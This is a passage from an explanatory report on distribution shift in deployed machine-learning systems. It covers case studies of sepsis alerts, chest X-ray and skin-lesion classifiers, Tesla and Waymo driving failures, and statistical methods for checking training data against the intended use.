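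They also compared standard training with their own method, which presents the pairs in stages from easy to hard. With the same data set, their method lowered the harmful-response rate to 7.5 per cent in the categories with little data and 4.4 per cent in the others. The amount of data in a category therefore doesn't determine the failure rate alone, although the rate in the categories with little data was still about 1.7 times the rate in the others.

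The held-back test set barely showed this improvement. On pairs from the training pool, the new method raised the share of pairs in which the model preferred the safe response by 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the model. On the three outside collections, it cut harmful responses from 23.5 to 9.9 per cent on average. These measures differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a developer who compared the methods only on the held-back pairs would have seen almost no reason to prefer one over the other.

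### Concentrated, silent and confident errors

At the hospital with an even mix of scanners, scanner B accounts for 8 percentage points of the 10 per cent error rate. These errors are harder to manage than errors that fall on patients at random. Taking a second image on the same machine may well repeat the mistake, because the machine's images cause it.

A shift in the input mix can raise expected harm by more than it raises the error rate, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose scanner B is used for the sickest patients, and a wrong answer there does five times as much harm as one on scanner A. Moving from the training mix to the even mix roughly doubles the error rate, from 4.6 to 10 per cent, but raises the expected harm per image more than fivefold, from 0.078 to 0.42, where 1 is the harm from one wrong answer on scanner A. The average error rate does not reflect most of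 this increase because it counts all errors equally.

Errors of this kind are also hard to notice. Mohseni and colleagues observe that monitors for conventional software use rules to detect hardware errors and crashes. A wrong prediction involves neither, so the hospital learns of the error only if someone later checks the patient, which is less likely after a report that the lungs are clear.

A shift weakens the obvious safeguard, a confidence threshold, because it makes the confidence scores unreliable. Suppose the hospital sends every report with a confidence below 90 per cent to a radiologist. If the model gives every answer a confidence of 95.4 per cent, as in the calibration example, about one in six of scanner B's reports will be wrong and none of them will go to the radiologist.

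## Failures recorded in deployed systems

The failures that researchers and regulators have documented in hospitals and on roads can show how systems fail, but the record is too patchy to give a failure rate. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them on their own patients. Few deployments of any kind have published outcomes, and journals and newspapers are more likely to report a dramatic failure than a year of uneventful use. The chest X-ray and skin lesion cases below are tests of image classifiers, not records of live use, but they are useful because researchers could experiment on the models, which is seldom possible when a system is helping to treat patients.

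### A sepsis alert trained on a different outcome

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. More than half of these hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News (*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*), and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

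Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. The model flagged nearly one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those had sepsis. It caught 33 per cent of the sepsis cases, according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Flagging the same number of patients at random would have caught nearly 20 per cent.

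Much of the gap comes from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Epic's model also took antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion of sepsis could raise the score. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites figures that fit this explanation. The model's reported success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87 to 63 per cent when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 per cent when they used only data from before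 anyone had ordered a blood culture.

Epic's labels in effect recorded whether a clinician was treating the patient for sepsis, while the hospital wanted to know whether the patient was developing it. This is a difference in p(y|x), as in concept shift, but it already existed when Epic trained the model and would have remained even if Michigan's patients had been identical to those in the training set. The evidence for this mismatch is strong, since Singh himself says that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two teams defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

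When Wong, Currey and colleagues ran the same model at four health systems with a single definition of sepsis, its AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The original model's coefficients are fixed, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes, so the variation must come from differences in the sites' patients, care or record-keeping.

The Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Label shift alone cannot explain differences in the model's AUC. The AUC compares patients who have sepsis with patients who don't, so it depends on p(x|y) and stays the same if only the frequency of sepsis changes. A likely reason for the worse performance is that people who are already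 very ill resemble sepsis patients more closely. Covariate shift, concept shift or both could explain these figures.

Label shift changes the share of alerts that are correct. An alert might catch 95 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of people without the condition. If 5 per cent of people have the condition, 83 per cent of alerts are correct, but if 0.5 per cent have it, only 32 per cent are. *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* (Challen, 2019) describes a possible example, the Apple Watch's alert for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Many wearers are young and at low risk, and in early results follow-up recordings confirmed only 34 per cent of alerts. The low figure may not be due to label shift, because this rhythm comes and goes and a later recording can miss it.

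Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different algorithm and a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and a health system can train it further on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at four systems that had trained the model this way.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis (%) | 5.9 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
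| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department (%) | 38.9 | 44.2 | 71.5 | 60.3 |
| AUC, second version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis (%) | 13 | 26 | 25 | 20 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count (%) | 30.1 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 20.0 |

The second version beat the first at every site. The contribution of local training is unknown, because Epic changed the algorithm and the definition at the same time and no site tried the new version without local training. The AUCs exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up almost a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A threshold chosen at one site can also work poorly at another. Emory's threshold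 of 37 would catch fewer than 60 per cent of cases at Michigan. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model, compared with 95 using the new one.

### Michigan switches off the alert

The original model caused a separate problem at Michigan in 2020, when nurses reported too many sepsis alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the hospital's governing committee for clinical AI, report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the committee made the decision. They attribute the false alarms to a change in the hospital's patients, which altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis.

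*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured the increase in sepsis alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients on an average day and the model flagged 953 of them, or 9 per cent. Three weeks after it, the number of patients had fallen by 35 per cent to 6,634, but the number flagged had risen by 43 per cent to 1,363, or 21 per cent of patients.

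Cancelled operations explain part of this. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts would have come from 14 per cent of the remaining patients. The further rise to 21 per cent required about 410 more alerts a day, from new patients or sicker ones. The effect also varied between hospitals, with larger ones generally having a higher proportion of patients with alerts and smaller ones showing no consistent pattern.

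An alert depends only on a patient's recorded data, so the counts are firm evidence that p(x) changed but give no information about p(y|x). Measuring p(y|x) would have required checking which flagged patients had sepsis, and the 24-hospital study did not assess accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. A fever that once suggested a bacterial infection could now just as well mean COVID-19, so the same recorded values would carry a different risk of bacterial sepsis. This would be a change in the mix of sources, with COVID-19 patients as the new source, and would be concept shift for any model whose inputs did not identify them.

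Some of the extra alerts may also have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave of COVID-19 went to intensive care or died. But a correct alert could still be disruptive, because staff were scarce and many hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection.

The pandemic also affected a model that had already performed poorly at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Even so, the hospital later resumed the original model's alerts and was using them when it introduced the second version in late 2024.

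### A chest X-ray model that recognised the hospital

Experiments on chest X-rays provide evidence about the cause of failure. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They tested the networks on images from both sources and from a third, the Indiana University network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2 per cent of NIH's and 1.0 per cent of Indiana's. The table gives the AUCs.

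| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test and 0.815 in Indiana. At each of its two training hospitals separately, it did no better than in Indiana. The pooled score was high because the model could use differences between the hospitals. If a patient with pneumonia and a patient without it are drawn at random from the combined images, there is about a 73 per cent chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A model can rank that pair correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking images only by their hospital's rate of pneumonia gave an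 AUC of 0.861. They also trained a network that correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

To test whether networks use the hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the networks performed similarly on the pooled test and in Indiana. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the pooled score rose but performance in Indiana did not improve. Because the researchers varied each hospital's rate while keeping the overall frequency of pneumonia constant, the cause is more firmly established than in the other cases here. The network used the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

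The performance losses between NIH and Mount Sinai are harder to attribute. The two populations differed by 16 years in average age, and a different automated system labelled each site's images from the written reports. Covariate shift and a difference in the labels could each have contributed.

Later studies found similar problems with COVID-19 models. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) reports that networks for detecting the disease on X-rays were accurate on images from sources they had trained on but poor on images from other sources. The networks could pick up differences between X-ray machines or in how patients were positioned. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 classifier had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another, though both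 sets came from the same institution and their dates partly overlapped.

### Skin lesions with too few examples

Skin-lesion classifiers are the clearest case of skew. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) reports that Daneshjou and colleagues tested several on a varied set of clinical images with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. The classifiers did worse on darker skin and uncommon diseases, but further training on suitable images narrowed the gap.

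The effect of that training is the best evidence for skew, because adding images of darker skin would not have helped if they had simply contained less information about the disease. Skin tone may not have been the only problem, since lesion types and disease prevalence also differ between image collections. According to the review, balancing patient demographics does not by itself remove the bias.

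The same review describes a larger drop in a 2019 competition run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy was 82.0 per cent on a familiar benchmark and 58.8 per cent on images chosen to reflect the variety of clinical practice. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis, so pure label shift, a change only in how common the diagnoses are, cannot explain the drop. Diagnoses absent from the training set (a lack of support) caused particular difficulty, and flaws in the images affected some diagnoses more than others.

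Recent research still finds this disparity. The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) found that the pooled AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. It also found that performance was best in specialist settings and worst with smartphone images, so the people most likely to use an app without a doctor may get the least reliable answers. The disparity is also hard to measure. According to *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026), the main image set designed for diversity of skin tone is still small, and researchers usually sort patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which was never meant as a general measure of skin tone.

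### Models that kept their accuracy

A model can perform well after moving to a new hospital. Sepsis Watch, a neural network that Duke University Hospital deployed in its emergency department, was later tested at Summa Health, a community health system. The test covered 205,005 encounters in four emergency departments, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. The review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026) calls the model's performance across health systems strong but says such results remain uncommon.

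Similar cases may have helped the model work at both a university hospital and a community one. Duke and Summa both used it in emergency departments, where patients arrive with infections they caught elsewhere. In the four-system study by Wong and colleagues, Epic's second version also did better at the systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and they suggest that sepsis acquired in hospital is harder to predict.

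Two of Zech and colleagues' comparisons are sometimes taken as evidence that a network can perform as well at a new hospital, since neither single-hospital network did significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where it was trained. But the Indiana data included only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the NIH network's AUC there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is compatible with either a serious loss or an improvement.

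Good average performance at a new site can also hide failures on unusual patients. In *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026) studied models that predict falls and models that hospitals use to compare intensive care units, and found that both made worse predictions for out-of-distribution patients. An intensive care unit that treats many unusual cases may therefore get a misleading quality rating.

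### Driver assistance in glare and fog

Regulators have more power to demand information about vehicles, but there is less public evidence about how the failures happen. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system, after reports of crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian. The investigation examined the part of the system that should detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) put the number of vehicles under investigation at about 2.4 million.

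In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can pursue a recall. By then it had reports of nine incidents, including one fatal crash and two with injuries, and was examining six more, as Just Auto reported in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla had updated the detection software after the fatal crash, but the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles and was still under way on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for further data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

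Covariate shift is one possible explanation, if the training data had few scenes with glare or dust. But the agency describes these conditions as common on roads, and the public documents don't establish how often they occurred in Tesla's training data. Another possible explanation is that the cameras didn't capture enough information. If glare hides the car ahead, the image lacks the information needed to brake, and training on similar images can't restore it. Radar would have provided a second source of information in such conditions, but Tesla began removing it in 2021. The evidence supports the conclusion that the system failed to detect degraded inputs, but it doesn't establish what role the training data played.

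The nine incidents can't be converted into a rate because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles drivers covered in fog or glare with the system on. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's internal data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

### Robotaxis in floodwater and near school buses

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, Texas. The floodwater swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had needed rescue from high water in the city on 4 April. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Because cars in a fleet run identical software, their errors are less independent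 than those of the same number of human drivers.

The software had recognised the hazard, so this was not clearly an out-of-distribution input. It slowed the car and then let it drive on into the water, as IBTimes UK reported in *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). The fault was therefore at least partly in the response. Flooded fast roads may have been rare in the data Waymo used to develop that response, which would make skew a contributing cause, but the regulator's published account does not establish this.

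Waymo first narrowed the operating domain by tightening restrictions on driving in bad weather, changing the cars' maps and suspending service in San Antonio. In mid-May it was still developing the permanent software fix. A month later the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.

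Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. These failures are harder to blame on unfamiliar inputs, because a stopped bus with flashing red lights is an ordinary sight with a fixed legal meaning. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 and said that the corrected software had been fully in place since 17 November. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). The later incidents show that the problem continued, but not that the correction had no effect, since almost a year had passed and the number of incidents depends on how many stopped buses the cars met. Waymo's filing reported no collisions.

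Waymo's overall safety record is compatible with all of these failures. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to company data from 170 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Flooded roads have almost no effect on an average over that many miles, so a car that failed on every one of them could still have an excellent record. To find the failure rate on flooded roads, Waymo would have to count the floods its cars handled correctly as well as those they drove into.

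## Checking the training data against the intended use

Developers and buyers can find many of these problems before release. The procedure starts with the cheapest checks:

1. Write down the operating domain.
2. Count the training and test cases for each combination of conditions that matters for harm.
3. Collect unlabelled inputs from the site and test whether they differ from the training inputs.
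4. Label some of them to find out whether p(y|x) has changed.
5. Decide which problem is present.

A hospital already has the X-rays it needs to compare inputs. Labels take more work to get, because a radiologist has to read each image or someone has to find out what happened to the patient.

### The operating domain

A description of an operating domain is useful if it lets someone decide whether a particular case belongs to the domain. "For use in hospitals" doesn't settle whether an X-ray system may read a child's scan. A better description would give the patients' ages, the scanner models, whether patients stand or lie in bed, and whether doctors use the system for screening or in emergencies. For a car, it would cover road types, speeds, light and weather.

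Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw a diagram of how the domain relates to the model. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could encounter. The operating domain, C, lies inside W. The model has learned only a part of C, labelled M. M contains gaps, labelled B, where the model makes errors because of its structure or the way its developers trained it.

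Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside C. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside C but outside M. A sign lies in B if the model never learned it because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

The developers need to handle these cases differently. For Chinese signs, they need to keep the car in Europe or make it recognise that it can't read the sign, but they don't need to collect images. For the rare European sign, they need more images. More images may not help with the sign in B, just as more images in the same proportions did not help the model with one brightness setting for two scanners.

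Hodge and colleagues call the rare European sign out-of-distribution with respect to the model, although it is inside the operating domain. Here it counts as skew, because the sign belongs to the training distribution but has too few examples. The difference matters when a vendor claims to detect "out-of-distribution" inputs, since a detector that flags Chinese signs may not flag rare European ones.

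The operating domain specifies conditions but not how often they occur. "Adults with suspected pneumonia" describes both a hospital whose patients are mostly 40 and one whose patients are mostly 75, though p_use differs greatly between them. The description should therefore include the expected share of each important group. Even with a defined domain, someone could still submit a child's scan. Hodge and colleagues point out that safety guarantees lapse outside the domain, and that it is difficult to recognise when a system has left it in a complex environment. For a car that can drive anywhere without a human, C is the same as W, so its developers cannot exclude any conditions.

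### How many cases are enough

A cell is one combination of conditions, such as fog at night on a rural road. The number of test cases in a cell limits what the developers can claim about the error rate there. Suppose the model makes no errors on n independent test cases. If its true error rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

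(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With no errors, 300 cases support the claim "below 1 per cent", and 30 cases support only "below 10 per cent". If the model makes one error, "below 1 per cent" needs about 475 cases, and with two errors it needs about 630.

A test set must contain enough cases of the kind the claim is about. To claim that a model misses fewer than 1 per cent of pneumonias, developers need 300 images that show pneumonia, however many images of healthy lungs they have. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, collecting 300 cases would take about 3 million consecutive patients, so developers have to search for cases, for example in several hospitals' archives. They can use the resulting test set to measure the share of cases the model misses, but not the share of its alerts that are correct, because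 the disease is far more common in the test set than among the patients the model will see.

The number of test examples falls quickly as conditions are combined. In a test set of 10,000 independent road scenes, 5 per cent might be at night, 4 per cent in fog and 2 per cent with a pedestrian in the road. That gives 500, 400 and 200 scenes respectively, but if the conditions occur independently, the expected number of scenes with all three is 0.4. The test set probably has no scene with a pedestrian in the road in fog at night, and a summary that lists each condition separately would not show this gap.

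Testing every combination of conditions is seldom practical. Four kinds of light, five of weather and six of road make 120 cells, which would need 36,000 test cases at 300 each. Even then, if the true error rate were 1 per cent in every cell, about six of the 120 would show no errors by chance. It makes more sense to choose the cells where an error would do most harm and test those thoroughly.

There is no comparable formula for the number of training cases a cell needs, because that number depends on how much the model can carry over from similar cells. In Kumar and colleagues' safety-training study, failure rates did not simply follow each category's share of the data. A low training count is a reason to test a cell, because only testing can show whether the model fails there.

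### Groups that no variable records

Developers can count cases only by the information in their records, and a single label often covers several kinds of case that look different and vary in how dangerous they are. Medical imaging researchers call this problem hidden stratification.

Doctors treat many collapsed lungs by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. Suppose that 80 per cent of the test images labelled "collapsed lung" show a drain, and that a model detects 95 per cent of those cases but only 55 per cent of the rest. Its reported detection rate is 87 per cent, but it misses almost half of the patients without a drain, who are the ones who still need a diagnosis. Counting the test images by each recorded variable would not reveal this problem, even if the set contained thousands of collapsed lungs, because no variable records the drain.

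Before testing, specialists can look for such groups by listing the varieties within each label and marking them on a sample of images. This finds only the varieties they think of. They can also examine the model's errors for a common feature, which works if the group is large enough to have produced several errors. An algorithm can sort the images within a label into clusters, though the clusters may reflect something irrelevant, such as brightness. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, a group that makes up 1 per cent of a label has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 300 randomly chosen images with that label, though whoever looks at them must still recognise it.

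### Ruling out differences in the code

Before comparing patients, developers should check that the training program and the live program compute the same features, most directly by running the same raw records through both and comparing the results field by field. Any mismatch is then a fault in the software, since both programs received the same records.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes automated checks based on a schema, a file that sets out what each feature should look like. The schema can specify a feature's type, the values it may take, and the share of records that must include it. It can also limit how much the feature's distribution may differ between training and live data.

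In one case, a team used machine learning to collect customer feedback within apps. Validation showed that a text feature had values in the live data that never occurred in the training data. The live system wrote the values in lower case, while the training data had capital letters inside them, so the model treated them as different values. The team converted the training data to lower case, and the model improved measurably.

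A buyer can make part of this comparison without the vendor's patient records. The tool described in Google Cloud's *Model monitoring overview* saves summary statistics when a model is trained and later compares live data with them. Google Cloud calls any significant difference "data skew", so the term covers differences caused by software faults as well as by real changes in the patients.

Covariate shift is easy to confuse with a change in p(y|x). Hodge and colleagues list a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit among the causes of covariate shift, but it also changes p(y|x), because a recorded temperature of 30 degrees is hot in Celsius and below freezing in Fahrenheit.

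### Testing whether the inputs differ

If the programs agree, any remaining difference comes from the cases themselves or the instruments that recorded them. The classifier two-sample test checks for such a difference without using outcomes. Developers take equal numbers of inputs from the training pool and the site and label each with its origin. They train a classifier on half of these to predict the origin and test it on the other half. If the two distributions are the same, the classifier does no better than chance. With 1,000 test inputs, chance accuracy falls between 47 and 53 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, so a score of 56 per cent is strong evidence of a difference.

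In the earlier example, 95 per cent of the training images came from scanner A and 5 per cent from scanner B, while the hospital used both equally. A classifier that recognises only the scanner and assigns every image from B to the hospital correctly classifies 95 per cent of the training images and 50 per cent of the hospital's, or 72.5 per cent overall. Fifty held-back images are usually enough to detect this difference. The classifier's probabilities also give the density ratio. If it correctly gives an image from B a 91 per cent chance of coming from the hospital, the odds are 10 to 1, so w(x) is 10.

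All images of one patient have to go into the same half. Otherwise the classifier can score well by recognising individual patients, and the test will indicate a shift where there is none.

The test is poor at finding small new groups. If 1 per cent of the hospital's images come from scanner C, which the training set lacks, and nothing else differs, even the best possible classifier can tell the hospital's images from the training images only 50.5 per cent of the time. Reliably distinguishing that from chance would take almost 80,000 held-back images. Checking the scanner's name in the files of 300 of the hospital's images would have a 95 per cent chance of finding C.

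Comparing variables one at a time can miss changes in how they occur together. Suppose that half the patients are elderly and half the images come from scanner B, both in training and at the hospital, but that the hospital sends all its elderly patients to B. Neither variable's distribution has changed. If age and scanner were unrelated in the training data, a classifier that uses both can still distinguish training records from hospital records with 75 per cent accuracy. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, warn that routine quality checks on health data miss such joint changes because they examine variables separately.

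*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared several tests for distribution shift on handwritten digits and small photographs. It applied ten artificial shifts, such as adding noise, rotating images and removing images from one class, and recorded how often each test detected a shift at the 5 per cent significance level.

| Method | Detected with 100 inputs (%) | With 1,000 (%) | With 10,000 (%) |
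|---|---|---|---|
| Model's class probabilities, compared one class at a time | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Raw pixels, compared one at a time | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 21 | 51 | 67 |
| Model's predicted classes | 22 | 46 | 57 |

The best method uses the developers' existing model. They run it on both sets of inputs and compare the probabilities it gives to each class, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They use a stricter threshold to account for the number of classes tested. The classifier two-sample test performs poorly with few inputs, partly because it needs half of them for training.

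With small samples, failing to detect a shift is weak evidence that there is none. When a shift affected only 10 per cent of the images, the best method detected it 25 per cent of the time with 100 inputs and 66 per cent with 10,000. With 100 inputs, it detected the removal of images from one class 7 per cent of the time.

Comparing the model's outputs also cannot reveal a change in inputs that the model does not use, such as a change in patients' ages when the model disregards age. Rabanser and colleagues accept that inputs can shift while the outputs keep the same distribution, but they suspect that this is exceedingly unlikely unless someone arranges it. The age example suggests that this is too optimistic, so it is safer to test the inputs as well.

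With enough data, a test will detect even trivial shifts, so a positive result doesn't mean that the shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed to come from one distribution. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but the difference did not appear to harm the model's accuracy.

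Later tools therefore measure the size of a shift as well. Fernández-Narro and colleagues' software calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance between hospitals or time periods, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It also scores how much each hospital's data differ from the rest. These measures don't show whether a shift causes harm, so the developers still need data on outcomes.

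### Why some labels are necessary

An unlabelled sample gives information only about p_use(x). The same inputs could occur with any relationship between input and outcome, so no test on inputs alone can detect concept shift. For example, no comparison of patients' records would have revealed the mismatch in Epic's sepsis labels. Detecting a change in outcomes from inputs requires a further assumption, such as label shift.

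Once the developers have some labels from the site, they can measure the model's error there, but the total doesn't identify the cause. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the increase in error into parts. Let r_train(x) and r_use(x) be the model's expected loss on input x under the training relation and the relation in use. These can be compared only on inputs that occur in both places, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution that is large only where both of the others are:

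s(x) ∝ p_train(x) p_use(x) / [ p_train(x) + p_use(x) ].

The increase in error is then the sum of three terms:

R_use − R_train = ( E_s[r_train] − E_train[r_train] ) + E_s[ r_use − r_train ] + ( E_use[r_use] − E_s[r_use] ).

The middle term holds the inputs fixed and changes p(y|x), so it measures the effect of that change. The first and last terms hold p(y|x) fixed and change the inputs. The first is large when familiar but difficult cases become more common, and the last is large when the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training.

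Suppose the hospital with an even mix of scanners also defines pneumonia differently, which raises the error rate by 3 percentage points on each scanner, from 4 to 7 per cent on A and from 16 to 19 per cent on B. The total error then rises from 4.6 to 13 per cent. The shared distribution gives A a weight of about 0.88 and B about 0.12, so the three terms are 0.9, 3.0 and 4.5 percentage points. The change of definition accounts for 3 points and the change of scanners for the other 5.4, which is the only part that reweighting the old training images could address.

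Cai and colleagues caution that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so it is best to add them together. Inputs with no training support pose a further difficulty. The shared distribution gives scanner C no weight, so all of C's errors fall into the last term, whatever their cause. If C's images also have a different relation to disease, the decomposition cannot detect the difference.

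Cai and colleagues' main example is a model that predicts employment from census data. Its predictions were correct for 70 per cent of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61 per cent in Maryland. If accuracy fell only because Maryland has more people of the kinds that were hard to predict in West Virginia, reweighting the West Virginia data may help. If similar people have different chances of employment in the two states, the developers need labels from Maryland or a new variable that explains the difference. If the errors concern groups that are rare in West Virginia, the developers can survey those groups in Maryland.

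Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used this decomposition to find which kind of shift most reduces accuracy on tabular data (records with a fixed set of variables). They examined 169 pairs of places or periods between which a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy. In 87 per cent of the pairs (80 per cent according to the paper's introduction), a change in p(y|x) accounted for more than half of the loss. The table gives some of their examples.

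| Prediction task | Trained on | Used on | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to p(y given x) (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi data | New York | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100 |
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 | 2017 | 6.4 | 13 |
| Income (simulated change of age mix) | Mostly younger people | Mostly older people | 11.2 | 0 |

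The result concerns shifts that did serious damage, so it doesn't mean that p(y|x) changes in most deployments. The data come from the US census and traffic records, and medical records may behave differently. Still, Wang, Liu and colleagues extended the work to eight data sets and 172 pairs in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, last revised August 2025), and again found that changes in p(y|x) were the most common kind.

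The likely reason is missing variables. A census record omits much of what determines a person's income, such as the local economy, and the omitted factors differ from place to place. An image usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) makes the same contrast, noting that good human labels are consistent from one image to another. A sepsis model that reads patient records is therefore more exposed to concept shift than a model trained to match a radiologist's reading of an X-ray. An image model loses this advantage when its labels come from outside the image, such as from a biopsy.

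### Choosing which cases to label

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate at the site. If the true rate is 10 per cent, 300 labels are enough to estimate it to within about 3.4 percentage points and show that it has risen from 4.6 per cent. Separating the causes requires more labels, because the developers would need about 840 to distinguish a rate of 13 per cent from the 10 per cent expected from the mix of scanners, even if they knew the 10 per cent exactly.

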